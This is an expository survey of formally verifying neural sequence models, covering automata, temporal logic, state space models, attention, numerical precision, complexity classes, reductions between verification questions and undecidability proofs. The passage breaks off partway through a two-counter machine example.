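# Formal verification of neural sequence models: satisfiability, reachability and guaranteed rejection

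## Sequence models as machines that accept or reject strings

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise specification on every input the specification covers. It was first developed for computer hardware and software. Neural networks are an unusual subject for it, because training produces them and nobody writes out their logic. But Bollig (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that a network carries out a precise sequence of instructions, just as a program does, so proofs about its behavior are possible in principle.

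A neural sequence model is a network that reads a string of symbols, such as the words of an email or the tokens of a chatbot prompt, and gives an output. The main families are recurrent networks, state space models and transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. Verifying such a model means determining whether it accepts at least one input, whether some input with a given property leads to a given output, or whether it rejects every input of an unwanted kind. All three questions require a way to treat the network, which computes with numbers, as a machine that accepts or rejects strings.

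### Words, languages and acceptance

An alphabet, usually written Σ, is a finite set of symbols. A word is a finite string of these symbols, and Σ* is the set of all words. For a language model, the alphabet is the vocabulary of tokens, so a prompt is a single word. A language is any set of words, and the language of a model is the set of words it accepts.

A network outputs numbers, so using it to accept or reject strings requires a rule for which outputs count as acceptance. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, let a model T accept the word w when T(w) = 1, and note that their results stay the same if the rule is T(w) ≥ c for some rational number c. Bollig's example of a threshold is a spam filter. The network reads an email, with each English word as one symbol, and outputs the probability that it is spam. The filter accepts an email, meaning it flags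 the email as spam, if this probability is at least a threshold θ chosen by the user. The filter's language is the set of emails it accepts. Raising θ shrinks this language, so the filter stops fewer legitimate emails but misses more spam. A classifier with many categories can be turned into an acceptor by treating one category as "yes" and accepting a string when that category has the highest score.

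A next-token predictor can be treated in the same way. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) represents it as a function f from words to symbols and defines a language L_a for each symbol a, consisting of all words w with f(w) = a. If a is the token "Yes", L_a contains exactly the prompts after which "Yes" is the model's top-ranked next token.

Models can also define languages in other ways. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) also studies models that output, after each symbol, the set of symbols that may come next. One additional layer turns such a model into an acceptor by checking that every symbol was in the set predicted just before it. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) surveys definitions including one in which a text generator's language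 is the set of words where every token had probability at least ε given the tokens before it.

### Finite automata and temporal logic

In the alphabet {a, b, c}, let a stand for a request, b for a reply and c for anything else. A simple requirement on words is that every a is later followed by a b. The word acb meets this requirement, but bca does not.

A finite automaton checks demands of this kind. It has a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol. The example needs only two states, "clear" and "waiting". The automaton starts in "clear", which is also its only accepting state. It moves to "waiting" on a, moves to "clear" on b, and stays in its current state on c. On acb it moves through "waiting", "waiting" and "clear", so it accepts. On bca it ends in "waiting", so it rejects. The regular languages are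 the languages that finite automata recognise.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such demands as formulas that are true or false at each position of a word. The formula a is true where the word has the symbol a. Formulas combine with "not", "and" and "or", and with two temporal operators. X φ ("next") holds at a position if φ holds at the following one. φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds at the current position or a later one, and φ holds at every position from the current one up to but not including that one. F φ ("φ holds now or later") stands for "true U φ", and G φ ("φ holds from now on") stands for "not F not φ". The running demand is G(a → F b), evaluated at the first position.

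A network that reads from left to right has access only to the current and earlier positions. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) therefore uses operators that look backward instead of forward, and evaluates formulas at the last position. The formula φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") holds if ψ held at some position up to now and φ has held at every position after it. The demand then becomes not((not b) S a), which holds exactly when every a has a b somewhere after it.

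LTL defines only the star-free languages, a proper subset of the regular languages. For example, a two-state automaton that switches state at every symbol recognises the words of even length, but no LTL formula defines them unless the logic is extended with predicates for counting positions modulo some number.

### Recurrent networks and state space models

A recurrent network keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state h, and updates it at each symbol:

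$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the t-th symbol and g is a small network. In Bollig's simple version, g multiplies the previous state and the encoded symbol by fixed weights, adds a constant and applies an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An output layer then takes the last state as input. Bollig suggests viewing the whole model as an automaton with infinitely many states, each a vector of real numbers.

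For example, let the state be a single number that starts at 0, and let $h_t = \max(0, h_{t-1} + u)$, where u is +1 for a, −1 for b and 0 for c. The network accepts if the last state is 0. It rejects aab, where the state runs 1, 2, 1, and accepts abb, where the state runs 1, 0, 0. The state counts open requests, so the network accepts exactly the strings in which every a has its own later b, a stricter condition than before. No finite automaton can check this condition, because the number of open requests has no upper limit.

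A state space model (SSM) restricts the update. One layer computes

$$h_t = \mathrm{gate}(x_t)\, h_{t-1} + \mathrm{inc}(x_t), \qquad z_t = \phi(h_t, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the vector for the t-th symbol, the gate is a matrix, inc is a vector, and φ is a nonlinear function, usually modelled as a small feed-forward network with ReLU. The outputs $z_t$ are the inputs of the next layer. Given the symbol, the new state depends linearly on the old one, and this restriction is what lets hardware process a long string in parallel, which an ordinary recurrent network does not allow.

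Theorists distinguish SSMs by their gates. A diagonal gate multiplies each coordinate of the state by its own number, which may depend on the current symbol. One coordinate is then enough to check that every a is later followed by b. The state starts at 0. The symbol a sets it to 1 (gate 0, increment 1), b sets it to 0 (gate 0, increment 0), and c leaves it unchanged (gate 1, increment 0). The state is therefore 1 exactly when some a has not yet been followed by b, and the model accepts if the state ends at 0. For example, the state runs 1, 1, 0 on acb and 0, 0, 1 on bca.

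In a time-invariant SSM, the gate is the same matrix for every symbol, but it need not be diagonal. Alsmann, Noori and Lange give an example with a two-number state, in which the gate swaps the two numbers and the increment is zero. The state starts at (1, 0) and alternates between (0, 1) and (1, 0) with each symbol, so it distinguishes strings of even length from those of odd length.

The two kinds of gate have different limits. Alsmann and colleagues proved that a diagonal SSM with non-negative gates and a fixed number of bits cannot recognise the even-length strings of a's. When the same symbol repeats, each coordinate of the first layer can only rise or only fall. It has finitely many possible values, so it eventually stops changing, and then the same happens in the next layer. Alsmann and colleagues also conjecture that time-invariant SSMs with fixed precision cannot evaluate "a since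 b".

The sign condition matters because a gate of −1 would let a single number alternate between 1 and −1 and so tell even from odd. Sarrof and colleagues found no published model with input-dependent gates that allows this. Mamba, Griffin and the others they surveyed keep such gates non-negative, while S4 and RetNet are time-invariant. The definition in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) puts no sign condition on diagonal gates, whereas the 2026 paper requires them to be non-negative.

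### Attention

A transformer has no running state. Each layer lets every position draw information directly from other positions, by a mechanism called attention. From the vector $x_j$ at each position j, three weight matrices produce a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. Position i compares its query with each key and takes a weighted sum of the values:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

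where d is the length of the key vectors. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ come from the scores $s_{ij}$, and there are several ways to get them. Softmax attention, the kind in practical use, sets $\alpha_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}$, so every position receives some weight. Average-hard attention divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score. Unique-hard attention puts all of it on one of them, the leftmost or the rightmost.

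Suppose an end marker follows the word, has query 1, and attends to the word's symbols. The symbols a and b have key 1, and c has key 0. The symbol a has value 1, and b and c have value 0. On the word acb, the scores are 1, 0, 1.

| Attention | Weights on acb | Output on acb | Output on bca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Average-hard | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
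| Unique-hard, leftmost | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unique-hard, rightmost | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rightmost version finds the most recent a or b and outputs 1 exactly when a request is waiting. Softmax and average-hard attention give the same output for both words because a weighted sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Lin and Barcelo state more generally that, without further information about positions, a transformer accepts either all reorderings of a word or none. Unique-hard attention gives different outputs for the two words in the table only because its tie-breaking rule depends on the order.

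Designers restore the order of the symbols in two ways. The first is masking, which hides part of the word from each position. Under future masking, position i attends only to positions up to i, and under strict future masking, only to those before i. With strict masking, the b in acb can attend to a and c but the b in bca can attend to nothing, so the layers above receive different vectors for the two b's. The second is positional encoding, in which the model adds a vector that depends on the position to the symbol's vector. The original transformer used sines and cosines of different frequencies. With only two coordinates, positions 0, 1 and 2 get (sin 0, cos 0) = (0, 1), (0.84, 0.54) and (0.91, −0.42), so an a at the start and an a at the end have different vectors.

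A full transformer layer applies attention, then a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, an acceptor accepts or rejects the string based on the output at one position, normally the final one. A chatbot also feeds each token it produces back in as input, and Strobl and colleagues report that such intermediate steps vastly increase what a transformer can compute.

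Theorists use hard attention as a simplification because the exponentials in softmax are awkward to reason about. It may be closer to how trained transformers behave than it looks. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) cites observations that trained transformers often concentrate attention on very few positions. It also notes that softmax transformers can in principle compute whether a symbol occurs an even number of times but fail to learn this in practice, and that unique-hard attention cannot compute it at all. However, a theorem about hard attention does not automatically apply to a softmax model.

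### Numerical precision

The formulas above use real numbers, but computers store numbers in a finite number of bits. Under fixed precision, every number has the same limited number of bits, however long the input. Under logarithmic precision, the number of bits may grow in proportion to log n for an input of length n. Under unlimited precision, there is no bound on the number of bits. Real systems run at fixed precision, but much of the theory assumes logarithmic or unlimited precision.

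One reason is that some operations fail on long inputs when the number of bits is constant. Uniform attention over 1,000 positions gives each a weight of 0.001. With eight bits after the binary point, the smallest positive number is 1/256, about 0.004, so every weight rounds to zero. Logarithmic precision avoids this and still needs few bits, since 10 bits are enough to count to a thousand and 20 to count to a million.

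Fixed precision also changes which language a model accepts. Suppose the request counter from the recurrent example has three bits, so it holds 0 to 7, and stays at 7 when a sum would exceed that, a convention called saturation that Alsmann and colleagues assume. After eight a's the counter is at 7, so seven b's bring it to 0 and the network accepts the word with one request still open. The network is now a finite automaton with eight states. In general, a hidden state of d numbers with b bits each has at most $2^{db}$ values. This number is finite but seldom small. For example, 64 numbers of 16 bits each allow $2^{1024}$ states, about $10^{308}$.

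Terms for precision mean different things in different papers. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses "fixed precision" to mean that numbers come from a finite set of floating-point values. The "finite precision" of Sarrof and colleagues limits only the digits after the point and leaves whole numbers unbounded, so the request counter would keep working forever. Results can also depend on when rounding happens. Adding a thousand numbers and rounding once may give a different result from rounding after every addition, so a proof about one procedure may not hold for the other.

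### Proof, testing and the cost of an answer

The three-bit counter shows how testing can mislead. It correctly classifies all 7,174,453 words of length 14 or less over {a, b, c}, including the empty word. Of the 14,348,907 words of length 15, it misclassifies only one, eight a's followed by seven b's. Random sampling at that length would almost certainly miss this word, but the fault is obvious from considering what happens at the value 7.

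Exhaustively testing a language model is infeasible even on short inputs, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens. Testers therefore sample inputs, which lets them estimate only how often the model fails. If a million independent random inputs produce no failure, then with 95 per cent confidence the failure rate on inputs from the same source is below about three in a million. The true rate may still be above zero, and the bound does not apply to inputs that an attacker chooses from another source. Such testing is conclusive only when it finds a witness, a concrete word that produces the behaviour in question.

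A proof covers every word that the specification describes, including words that were never tested. It holds for the model exactly as defined, including its rounding, and only for the property that was written down. Bollig notes that nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that someone with such a definition would probably not need the network.

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false claim and complete if it certifies every true one. Either guarantee is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "cannot tell" is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. Sälzer and colleagues aim to find out when an automatic method can be both.

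Some verification questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly on all instances. No automatic method for such a question can be both sound and complete for the whole class of models, but it may still be possible to answer the question for a particular model, or to use a sound method that sometimes gives up.

Where an algorithm exists, the next concern is its cost. Complexity theory measures this against the size n of the instance, meaning the description of the model together with the specification. Polynomial growth, such as n², is usually bearable. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is not: at n = 100 and a billion steps per second, 10,000 steps take a hundred-thousandth of a second and $2^{100}$ steps take some 40 trillion years. Four classes of question recur in the results on sequence models:

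- **NP** contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time; no polynomial-time algorithm is known for the hardest of them, and the known methods can take exponential time.
- **PSPACE** contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs, and the running time can be exponential.
- **NEXPTIME** is like NP with certificates that may be exponentially long, so even checking one can take exponential time, and trying them all can take doubly exponential time, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ.
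- **EXPSPACE** allows an exponential amount of memory, and again the running time can be doubly exponential.

Each class contains the ones listed before it. A question is hard for a class if every question in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, and complete for the class if it is also in the class. Questions that are hard for NEXPTIME or EXPSPACE provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. These statements concern the worst case among instances of a given size. Programs routinely solve large instances of NP-complete problems from industry, so a hardness result does not determine how well a solver will perform on a particular trained network.

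## Turning the three questions into one another

Let M(w) be the output of a model M on a word w, where M(w) = 1 means that M accepts w. Let P be the set of words with some input property, and let Q be a set of outputs. Each of the three questions then concerns the existence of a single word:

| Question | Formula | Effect of a witness |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | some w has M(w) = 1 | the answer is yes |
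| Reachability | some w in P has M(w) in Q | the answer is yes |
| Universal rejection | no w in P has M(w) = 1 | the claim is false |

Reachability is easy to misread when stated in English. Alsmann and Lange describe it as the question whether a model produces a specific output if the input satisfies some property. But "messages about refunds lead to the output *escalate*" can mean that some of these messages do, or that all of them do. The first reading is reachability with Q = {escalate}. The second holds exactly when no word in P leads to any other output, so it is again a claim that no witness exists, this time with Q containing every output except *escalate*.

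The two readings also differ when P is empty, since "some" is then false and "every" is true. A specification that mistakenly describes no words will therefore pass any "every" check. Confirming that P contains at least one word before trusting such a result rules out this error.

### Building the property into the model

A reduction is a procedure that turns every instance of one question into an instance of another with the same answer. Satisfiability reduces to reachability because it is the special case where P contains every word and Q contains only the output 1.

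For the opposite direction, we construct from M, P and Q a model C that accepts a word w exactly when w is in P and M(w) is in Q. Then C is satisfiable exactly when the answer to the reachability question is yes, and every word C accepts is a witness.

C contains a copy of M and a checker that reads the same word and outputs 1 if the word is in P. A small network at the end compares M's output with Q and combines the two results. In an SSM, the copy and the checker can run side by side, with their state vectors joined into one longer vector and their gates placed as blocks along the diagonal of the new gate. This keeps diagonal gates diagonal and constant gates constant, so C belongs to the same class of SSMs as its parts. If one part has fewer layers, extra layers with gate 0 can pass its values on unchanged. In a transformer, each part gets its own coordinates and attention heads.

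The comparison at the end uses small ReLU networks, which Alsmann and Lange call gadgets. The following one tests whether a whole number n equals b:

$$N_{=b}(n) = \mathrm{relu}\big(\mathrm{relu}(n-(b-1)) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(n-b)\big)$$

If n is below b, both inner terms are 0 and so is the output. At n = b the inner terms are 1 and 0, which gives 1. At n = b + 1 they are 2 and 2, which gives 0. For larger n the difference is negative, so the outer ReLU replaces it with 0. The gadget works only for whole numbers, since at n = b + ½ it outputs ½.

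A similar gadget tests whether n is at most b:

$$N_{\le b}(n) = \mathrm{relu}\big(\mathrm{relu}(b+1-n) - \mathrm{relu}(b-n)\big)$$

The "and" of k values, each 0 or 1, is $N_{=k}$ applied to their sum. If Q contains several outputs, C needs one equality gadget per output and adds up the results.

Models that output a probability need a different final step, because a ReLU network is continuous and cannot jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Suppose M accepts when its probability m is at least θ, where θ > 0, and let p be the checker's output. Then C can output min(m, p), which a ReLU network computes as m − relu(m − p), and use the same threshold θ. If w is outside P, then p = 0 and C rejects. If w is in P, then p = 1 and C accepts exactly when M does.

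### A filter and its loophole

A small filter illustrates the construction. Its alphabet is {x, y, z}, where x is a flagged symbol, y is a symbol that offsets it (such as a phrase that marks a message as a quotation), and z is anything else. The filter adds 1 for each x and subtracts 1 for each y. It accepts a word, meaning it lets the word through, if the total is at most 0. We want to know whether it rejects every word that contains x.

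Alsmann and Lange use a claim of this form, about a set of suspicious symbols, to show how verification leads to satisfiability. They negate the claim and look for a word containing x that the filter accepts.

A single SSM layer is enough for the combined model. It keeps the filter's total s and the number c of x's so far, both starting at 0. Both gates are 1, so the layer only adds. The increments for (s, c) are (1, 1) for x, (−1, 0) for y and (0, 0) for z. The output network accepts if s ≤ 0 and c > 0. It uses one copy of $N_{\le 0}$ to test s, another subtracted from 1 to test c, and an "and" to combine the results.

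| Word | s | c | s at most 0? | Contains x? | C accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | no | yes | no |
| y | −1 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| xxy | 1 | 2 | no | yes | no |
| xy | 0 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |

The witness also follows by algebra. Let e be the number of y's. A witness needs c ≥ 1 and c − e ≤ 0, so e ≥ c ≥ 1. The shortest witnesses are therefore xy and yx, and the claim is false. The inequality also describes every way of getting past the filter, which is to include at least as many excuses as flagged symbols.

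A weaker claim does hold. The filter rejects all of the infinitely many words that contain x but not y, because the total on such a word equals c, which is at least 1.

But the argument assumes exact whole numbers. Sälzer and colleagues allow fixed-width arithmetic to handle overflow either by saturating or by wrapping around. Suppose the total has three bits and wraps from 3 to −4. Then xxxx has the total −4, the filter accepts it, and even the weaker claim is false. With saturation, the total stays at 3 and the claim still holds. The checker inside C has the same problem with wrapping, because its count c also becomes −4 on xxxx, so a test for c ≥ 1 fails even though the word contains four x's. A safer checker sets a flag to 1 when it reads an x and never changes it afterwards.

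### Accepting only well-formed words

In an example from Sälzer and colleagues, a model should accept only words in which every key from a set K is immediately followed by a value from a set V, as a protocol for structured messages might require. The unwanted property P is then the set of words that break this rule, and the model must reject all of them. The negation of this requirement, that the model accepts at least one word in P, is a reachability question.

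With one key k, one value v and one other symbol o, an automaton with three states can detect malformed words. It starts in "fine" and moves to "expecting" when it reads k. From "expecting", v takes it back to "fine" and any other symbol takes it to "broken", which it never leaves. A word is malformed if the automaton ends in "expecting" or "broken", so kvo is well-formed, while kov and vk are malformed.

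The word vk shows why the specification has to be precise. Its key comes last, and someone who checks messages while they are still arriving might not want to count that as an error. The LTL formula F(k and not X v) does count it, because X v is false at the last position.

A model that accepts nothing satisfies this requirement. A useful specification therefore adds a second question, whether the model accepts at least one well-formed word, and the answer should be yes. Sälzer and colleagues use the same kind of negation to check candidate explanations of why a model rejects an input.

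### Comparing two models

Model M₁ is contained in model M₂ if M₂ accepts every word that M₁ accepts. A counterexample is a word with M₁(w) = 1 and M₂(w) ≠ 1, so containment holds exactly when a combined model that accepts exactly these words is unsatisfiable. The models are equivalent if each is contained in the other. When both outputs are always 0 or 1, a single gadget, $N_{=1}$, covers both directions. Applied to M₁(w) + M₂(w), it gives 1 if exactly one of the models accepts w, and 0 otherwise.

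Bollig's practical reason for wanting this is that a small network can safely replace a large one if the two are equivalent. Equivalence on all words fails if the networks differ on even one input. Bollig states equivalence only for inputs from a chosen set R, which takes the place of P in the combined model.

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, carry out such comparisons for programs in C-RASP, a small language based on counting positions, which researchers use as a stand-in for transformers. They translate both programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that has good verification tools. The two translations share only the input. Lustre programs run on endless streams, so the encoding puts an end marker after the word and then repeats a filler symbol forever. The tool then checks, for every correctly encoded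 stream, that if the first program has accepted when the end marker arrives, the second has too. One use is minimisation, where a search proposes a shorter program and the check confirms that it accepts the same words.

Satisfiability also reduces to equivalence. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) fix a transformer T₀ that accepts nothing and compare a given transformer with it. The given transformer accepts some input exactly when the two are not equivalent, so a method for deciding equivalence also decides satisfiability.

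### Robustness and fairness

A model M is locally robust at a word w₀ if small changes to w₀ do not alter the model's output. Let P be the set containing w₀ and its permitted variations, for instance the words that differ from w₀ in at most one position. If M rejects w₀, robustness means that M rejects every word in P, which is universal rejection. If M accepts w₀, robustness means that the model with output 1 − M(w) rejects every word in P. The filter above rejects xz but is not robust there, because replacing z with y gives xy, which it accepts.

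In this case P is finite, so exhaustive testing can in principle answer the question. A prompt of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 499,990 variants with exactly one replaced token and about 112 billion with exactly two.

Bollig also defines properties that involve two varying inputs. A classifier is robust on a whole set R if every input in R gets the same class as all inputs within distance ε of it. It is fair if any two inputs that differ only in sensitive features, such as gender or ethnicity, get the same class. These definitions apply to networks with a fixed number of inputs, but a similar condition for words also reduces to satisfiability if each symbol is replaced by a pair of symbols.

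For example, let m and f be tokens that reveal a person's gender. The sequence (a, a)(m, f)(b, b) stands for the two words amb and afb. One copy of M reads the left-hand symbols and another reads the right-hand ones. A checker confirms that every pair is either two identical symbols or m and f, and the equivalence gadget compares the two outputs. Any sequence that the combined model accepts gives two words that differ only in these tokens but for which M makes different decisions.

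The number of token pairs in this construction depends on which changes are permitted. The fairness check requires one pair for each token and two more for the swaps. Robustness against arbitrary replacements requires every possible pair, or 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000. Insertions and deletions are harder to express as pairs because they give the two words different lengths.

### When the property does not fit into the model

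The combined model is useful only if the verification method can handle its class of models. That class must be able to express P and allow the parts to be joined, and the growth from joining them must normally be at most polynomial.

Masked hard-attention transformers without positional encodings do not always meet the first condition. As mentioned earlier, *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* shows that they cannot tell odd counts from even ones. Let M be a transformer of this kind that accepts a word if every a is later followed by a b, and let P be the set of words with an odd number of a's. A combined model would have to accept exactly the words in P that M accepts. M accepts any word once a b is added to the end, so the combined model would in effect decide whether the number of a's is odd. No transformer in the class does this, whatever its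 size.

The question itself is easy, though. M accepts ab, and ab has one a.

The remedy is to combine M and P as automata, outside the network. The automaton for M's language, described earlier, has the states "clear" and "waiting", and the automaton for P has the states "even" and "odd". The product automaton runs both at once and has four states, one for each pair. It starts in (clear, even). Reading a takes it to (waiting, odd), and reading b then takes it to (clear, odd), where both automata accept. The symbols read along any path from the start to that state form a witness.

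Lin and Barcelo point out that an algorithm can convert every masked unique-hard attention transformer without positional encodings into a finite automaton. For this class, it is therefore decidable whether a model accepts any word, whether it accepts every word, and whether two models are equivalent or one contains the other. However, the automaton can be vastly larger than the transformer. Jiang and colleagues translate C-RASP into Lustre, where the translated program can also be combined with conditions that C-RASP cannot express. One such condition is that the number of a's is even, which Lustre can express with one true-or-false variable that flips at every a.

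A standard technique from automata theory avoids the conversion. It pairs each symbol with a claimed state of P's automaton after that symbol, so that ab becomes (a, odd)(b, odd). To check these states, a model only has to compare each position with the one before it, which masked hard attention can do. The copy of M reads only the original symbols. The combined model accepts some extended word exactly when M accepts some word in P, and removing the states from an accepted word leaves a witness. The search for a witness has to supply the correct states, and the transformer only checks that they are consistent, so it never computes parity.

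Size can be an obstacle even when the class can express P. Bergsträßer and colleagues show how to turn any LTL formula into a unique-hard attention transformer of polynomial size, so building in a property written in LTL causes only polynomial growth. For a star-free property given as an automaton, the best translation into LTL that they cite can produce a formula of exponential size. Adding claimed states also avoids this growth.

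### Searching for a witness and proving that there is none

Suppose a computer can work out M(w) for any word w and check whether w is in P. It can then test all words in order of length, and it will find a witness if there is one. For the filter, the search tests the empty word, x, y, z and xx before finding the witness xy, the sixth word. If there is no witness, the search never ends, and we can't tell at any point whether no witness exists or the search just hasn't reached one yet.

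Even when a witness exists, the search may take too long. If the filter added 20 for each x instead of 1, the shortest witnesses would have one x and twenty y's, and the list contains 5,230,176,601 shorter words. The inequality 20c − e ≤ 0 gives the answer immediately. Practical methods are fast because they reason about many words at once in this way.

The assumption that a computer can work out M(w) holds for ReLU networks with rational weights, but it may fail for softmax attention with unlimited precision. If an output is above a threshold, increasingly accurate approximations will eventually show that it is. If the output exactly equals the threshold, they may never show whether it is above, below or equal. This problem does not arise at fixed precision, because every output is the result of a finite calculation.

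Confirming that no witness exists means ruling out every word in P. If P is finite, it is enough to test each word. If P is infinite, an argument such as the one about words with x and without y can rule them all out. A theorem that bounds the length of the shortest witness, if one exists, also works, because the search can stop at that length. With an automaton, one can search through states instead of words and stop after visiting every reachable state.

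The answers also differ in how easily someone else can check them. Anyone can confirm a witness by running the model on it once and checking that it is in P, even if the tool that found it is unreliable. If a tool reports that there is no witness, the user has to trust the tool or ask for a proof that a separate program can check.

### Which results carry over

If question A reduces to question B, an algorithm for B also answers A, so if A is hard, B is too. Satisfiability is a special case of reachability, so every lower bound for satisfiability also applies to reachability. This is why Sälzer and colleagues study satisfiability, although they grant that it may look artificial. It is rarely interesting on its own, since most useful classifiers accept something, but a proof that it is hard or undecidable does not depend on any particular specification. Bollig argues similarly that because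 no algorithm decides whether a recurrent network's language is empty, most non-trivial verification tasks for these networks are also undecidable.

Hardness carries over from satisfiability to reachability because P may be the set of all words, but it need not carry over when P is restricted. For example, local robustness with a finite P is decidable for every model with computable outputs, even in classes where satisfiability is undecidable.

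Algorithms for satisfiability carry over to reachability only if the combined model stays within the class, and Sälzer and colleagues warn that complex specifications may require more computation. P can make reachability hard even if M is trivial. For example, take five automata that check whether the length of a word is divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. Together they have 28 states, but the shortest non-empty word that all five accept has 2,310 symbols. In general, deciding whether several automata accept a common word is PSPACE-complete. Reachability is therefore PSPACE-hard when P is a list of automata that must all accept, even if M accepts every word.

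Universal rejection reverses the answer to a reachability question, and whether this changes the difficulty depends on the complexity class. It makes no difference for PSPACE and EXPSPACE, because an algorithm that answers one question can answer the other using the same memory by swapping yes and no. It can matter for NP, which requires short certificates only for yes answers. If inputs have at most n symbols, a witness is such a certificate for satisfiability. For universal rejection, a witness certifies a no answer, which places the question in coNP. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, in which case some true claims of universal rejection have no short proof, even with this limit on input length.

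## Why no algorithm answers the questions for every model

Testing all words in order of length finds a witness if one exists, but never ends if there is none. For recurrent networks, SSMs and transformers whose arithmetic can become more precise as the input gets longer, no algorithm can recognise every model that has no witness. Satisfiability is undecidable for these classes, and so are reachability and universal rejection.

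### From halting programs to accepted words

The proofs rely on the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing's 1936 work showed that no program H can decide this correctly for all programs. If H existed, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text. If p stops, D loops forever; otherwise, D stops. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, so H cannot exist.

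A reduction extends this result to neural networks by turning a program into a model that accepts at least one word exactly when the program halts. An algorithm for satisfiability would therefore also solve the halting problem.

A powerful model can run the program itself, using the input word only to count steps. A weaker model can read the input word as a record of the program's run and check it. Checking a run requires a much less powerful model than carrying it out, so the question is undecidable even for very simple networks.

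### Recurrent networks

Bollig cites the classic proof by Siegelmann and Sontag that recurrent networks can simulate every Turing machine. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a finite set of states and an unlimited tape for memory. A recurrent network has a fixed number of state values, but with unlimited precision each value can have any number of digits and so can hold a stack of bits.

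For example, let s encode a stack of bits as a base-4 fraction, with the digit 1 for each 0 bit and the digit 3 for each 1 bit. Pushing a bit b onto the stack replaces s with s/4 + (2b + 1)/4. If the top bit is 0, s lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and if it is 1, s lies between 3/4 and 1. The gap lets a small ReLU network read the top bit exactly. Two such stacks hold the tape to the left and right of the machine's current position.

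We turn the simulation into a satisfiability question by using an alphabet with one symbol, z. The network starts with the machine's input stored in its state, continues the simulation each time it reads z, and accepts once the machine has halted. It therefore accepts some word zz…z exactly when the machine halts.

Bollig's own proof has the network check a proposed solution to a puzzle, Post's correspondence problem. Each symbol stands for a card with one string of bits on the top and another on the bottom. A solution is a non-empty sequence of cards for which the joined top strings equal the joined bottom strings. No algorithm decides whether a given set of cards has a solution. Suppose there are two cards:

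| Card | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| a | 110 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 101 |

The word ab is a solution, because both rows read 1101. The word ba is not, because its rows read 1110 and 1011.

The network compares the two rows by turning each into a number. It starts at 0, and each bit u changes the current value v to v/2 + u/2. For 1101, the values are 1/2, 3/4, 3/8 and 11/16. Bollig uses cards on which every string starts with 1, so different strings always give different numbers.

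The network computes p = ½(t + 1 − m), where t and m are the numbers for the top and bottom rows. This equals ½ exactly when the rows are equal. On ab, t and m are both 11/16, so p = ½. On ba, they are 7/16 and 13/16, so p = 5/16. If the acceptance rule is "at least some threshold" instead of "equal to ½", the network can output p(1 − p) with a threshold of ¼, because p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of ¼ only at p = ½.

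Card a adds three bits to the top row and card b adds only one, so the update has to divide by 8 or by 2 depending on the symbol, but the weights of a simple recurrent network are fixed. Bollig solves this problem with probabilistic automata, which are finite automata that choose their next state at random. The numbers t, m and p become probabilities of ending in an accepting state, and the network's hidden state lists the probability of being in each state of the automaton. Each automaton state gets one copy per symbol. The copy for symbol a computes relu(z + e − 1), where z is the probability that flows into it and e is 1 if the current symbol is a and 0 otherwise. When another symbol arrives, z − 1 is at most 0, so the copy outputs 0.

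The resulting network has one ReLU layer for its state and one output value s, which passes through the sigmoid function σ(s) = eˢ/(eˢ + 1). In a language model with two output tokens, whose scores are s and 0, softmax gives the first token probability σ(s). It is therefore also undecidable whether some prompt makes a recurrent language model give a chosen token a probability of at least ½. Bollig notes that recent work extends the translation of automata into networks to cover probabilistic automata that generate strings, as language models do.

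### State space models

Alsmann and Lange proved that satisfiability is also undecidable for SSMs, even though SSMs update their state linearly. The SSMs in their proof have only three layers, and every gate is diagonal and the same for all symbols, so the result covers both diagonal and time-invariant SSMs.

The proofs start from two-counter machines, also called Minsky machines. Such a machine has a finite set of states and two counters that hold non-negative whole numbers. In each state it either adds 1 to a particular counter, or tests a particular counter and subtracts 1 if it is above 0. Marvin Minsky showed that two counters are enough to simulate any program, so no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it reaches its final state.

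The following machine uses just one counter, which starts at 0:

- In state p, it adds 1 and goes to q.
- In state q, it goes to r, and subtracts 1 first if the counter is above 0.
- In state r, it goes to f if the counter is 0, and otherwise subtracts 1 and stays in r.
- State f is final.

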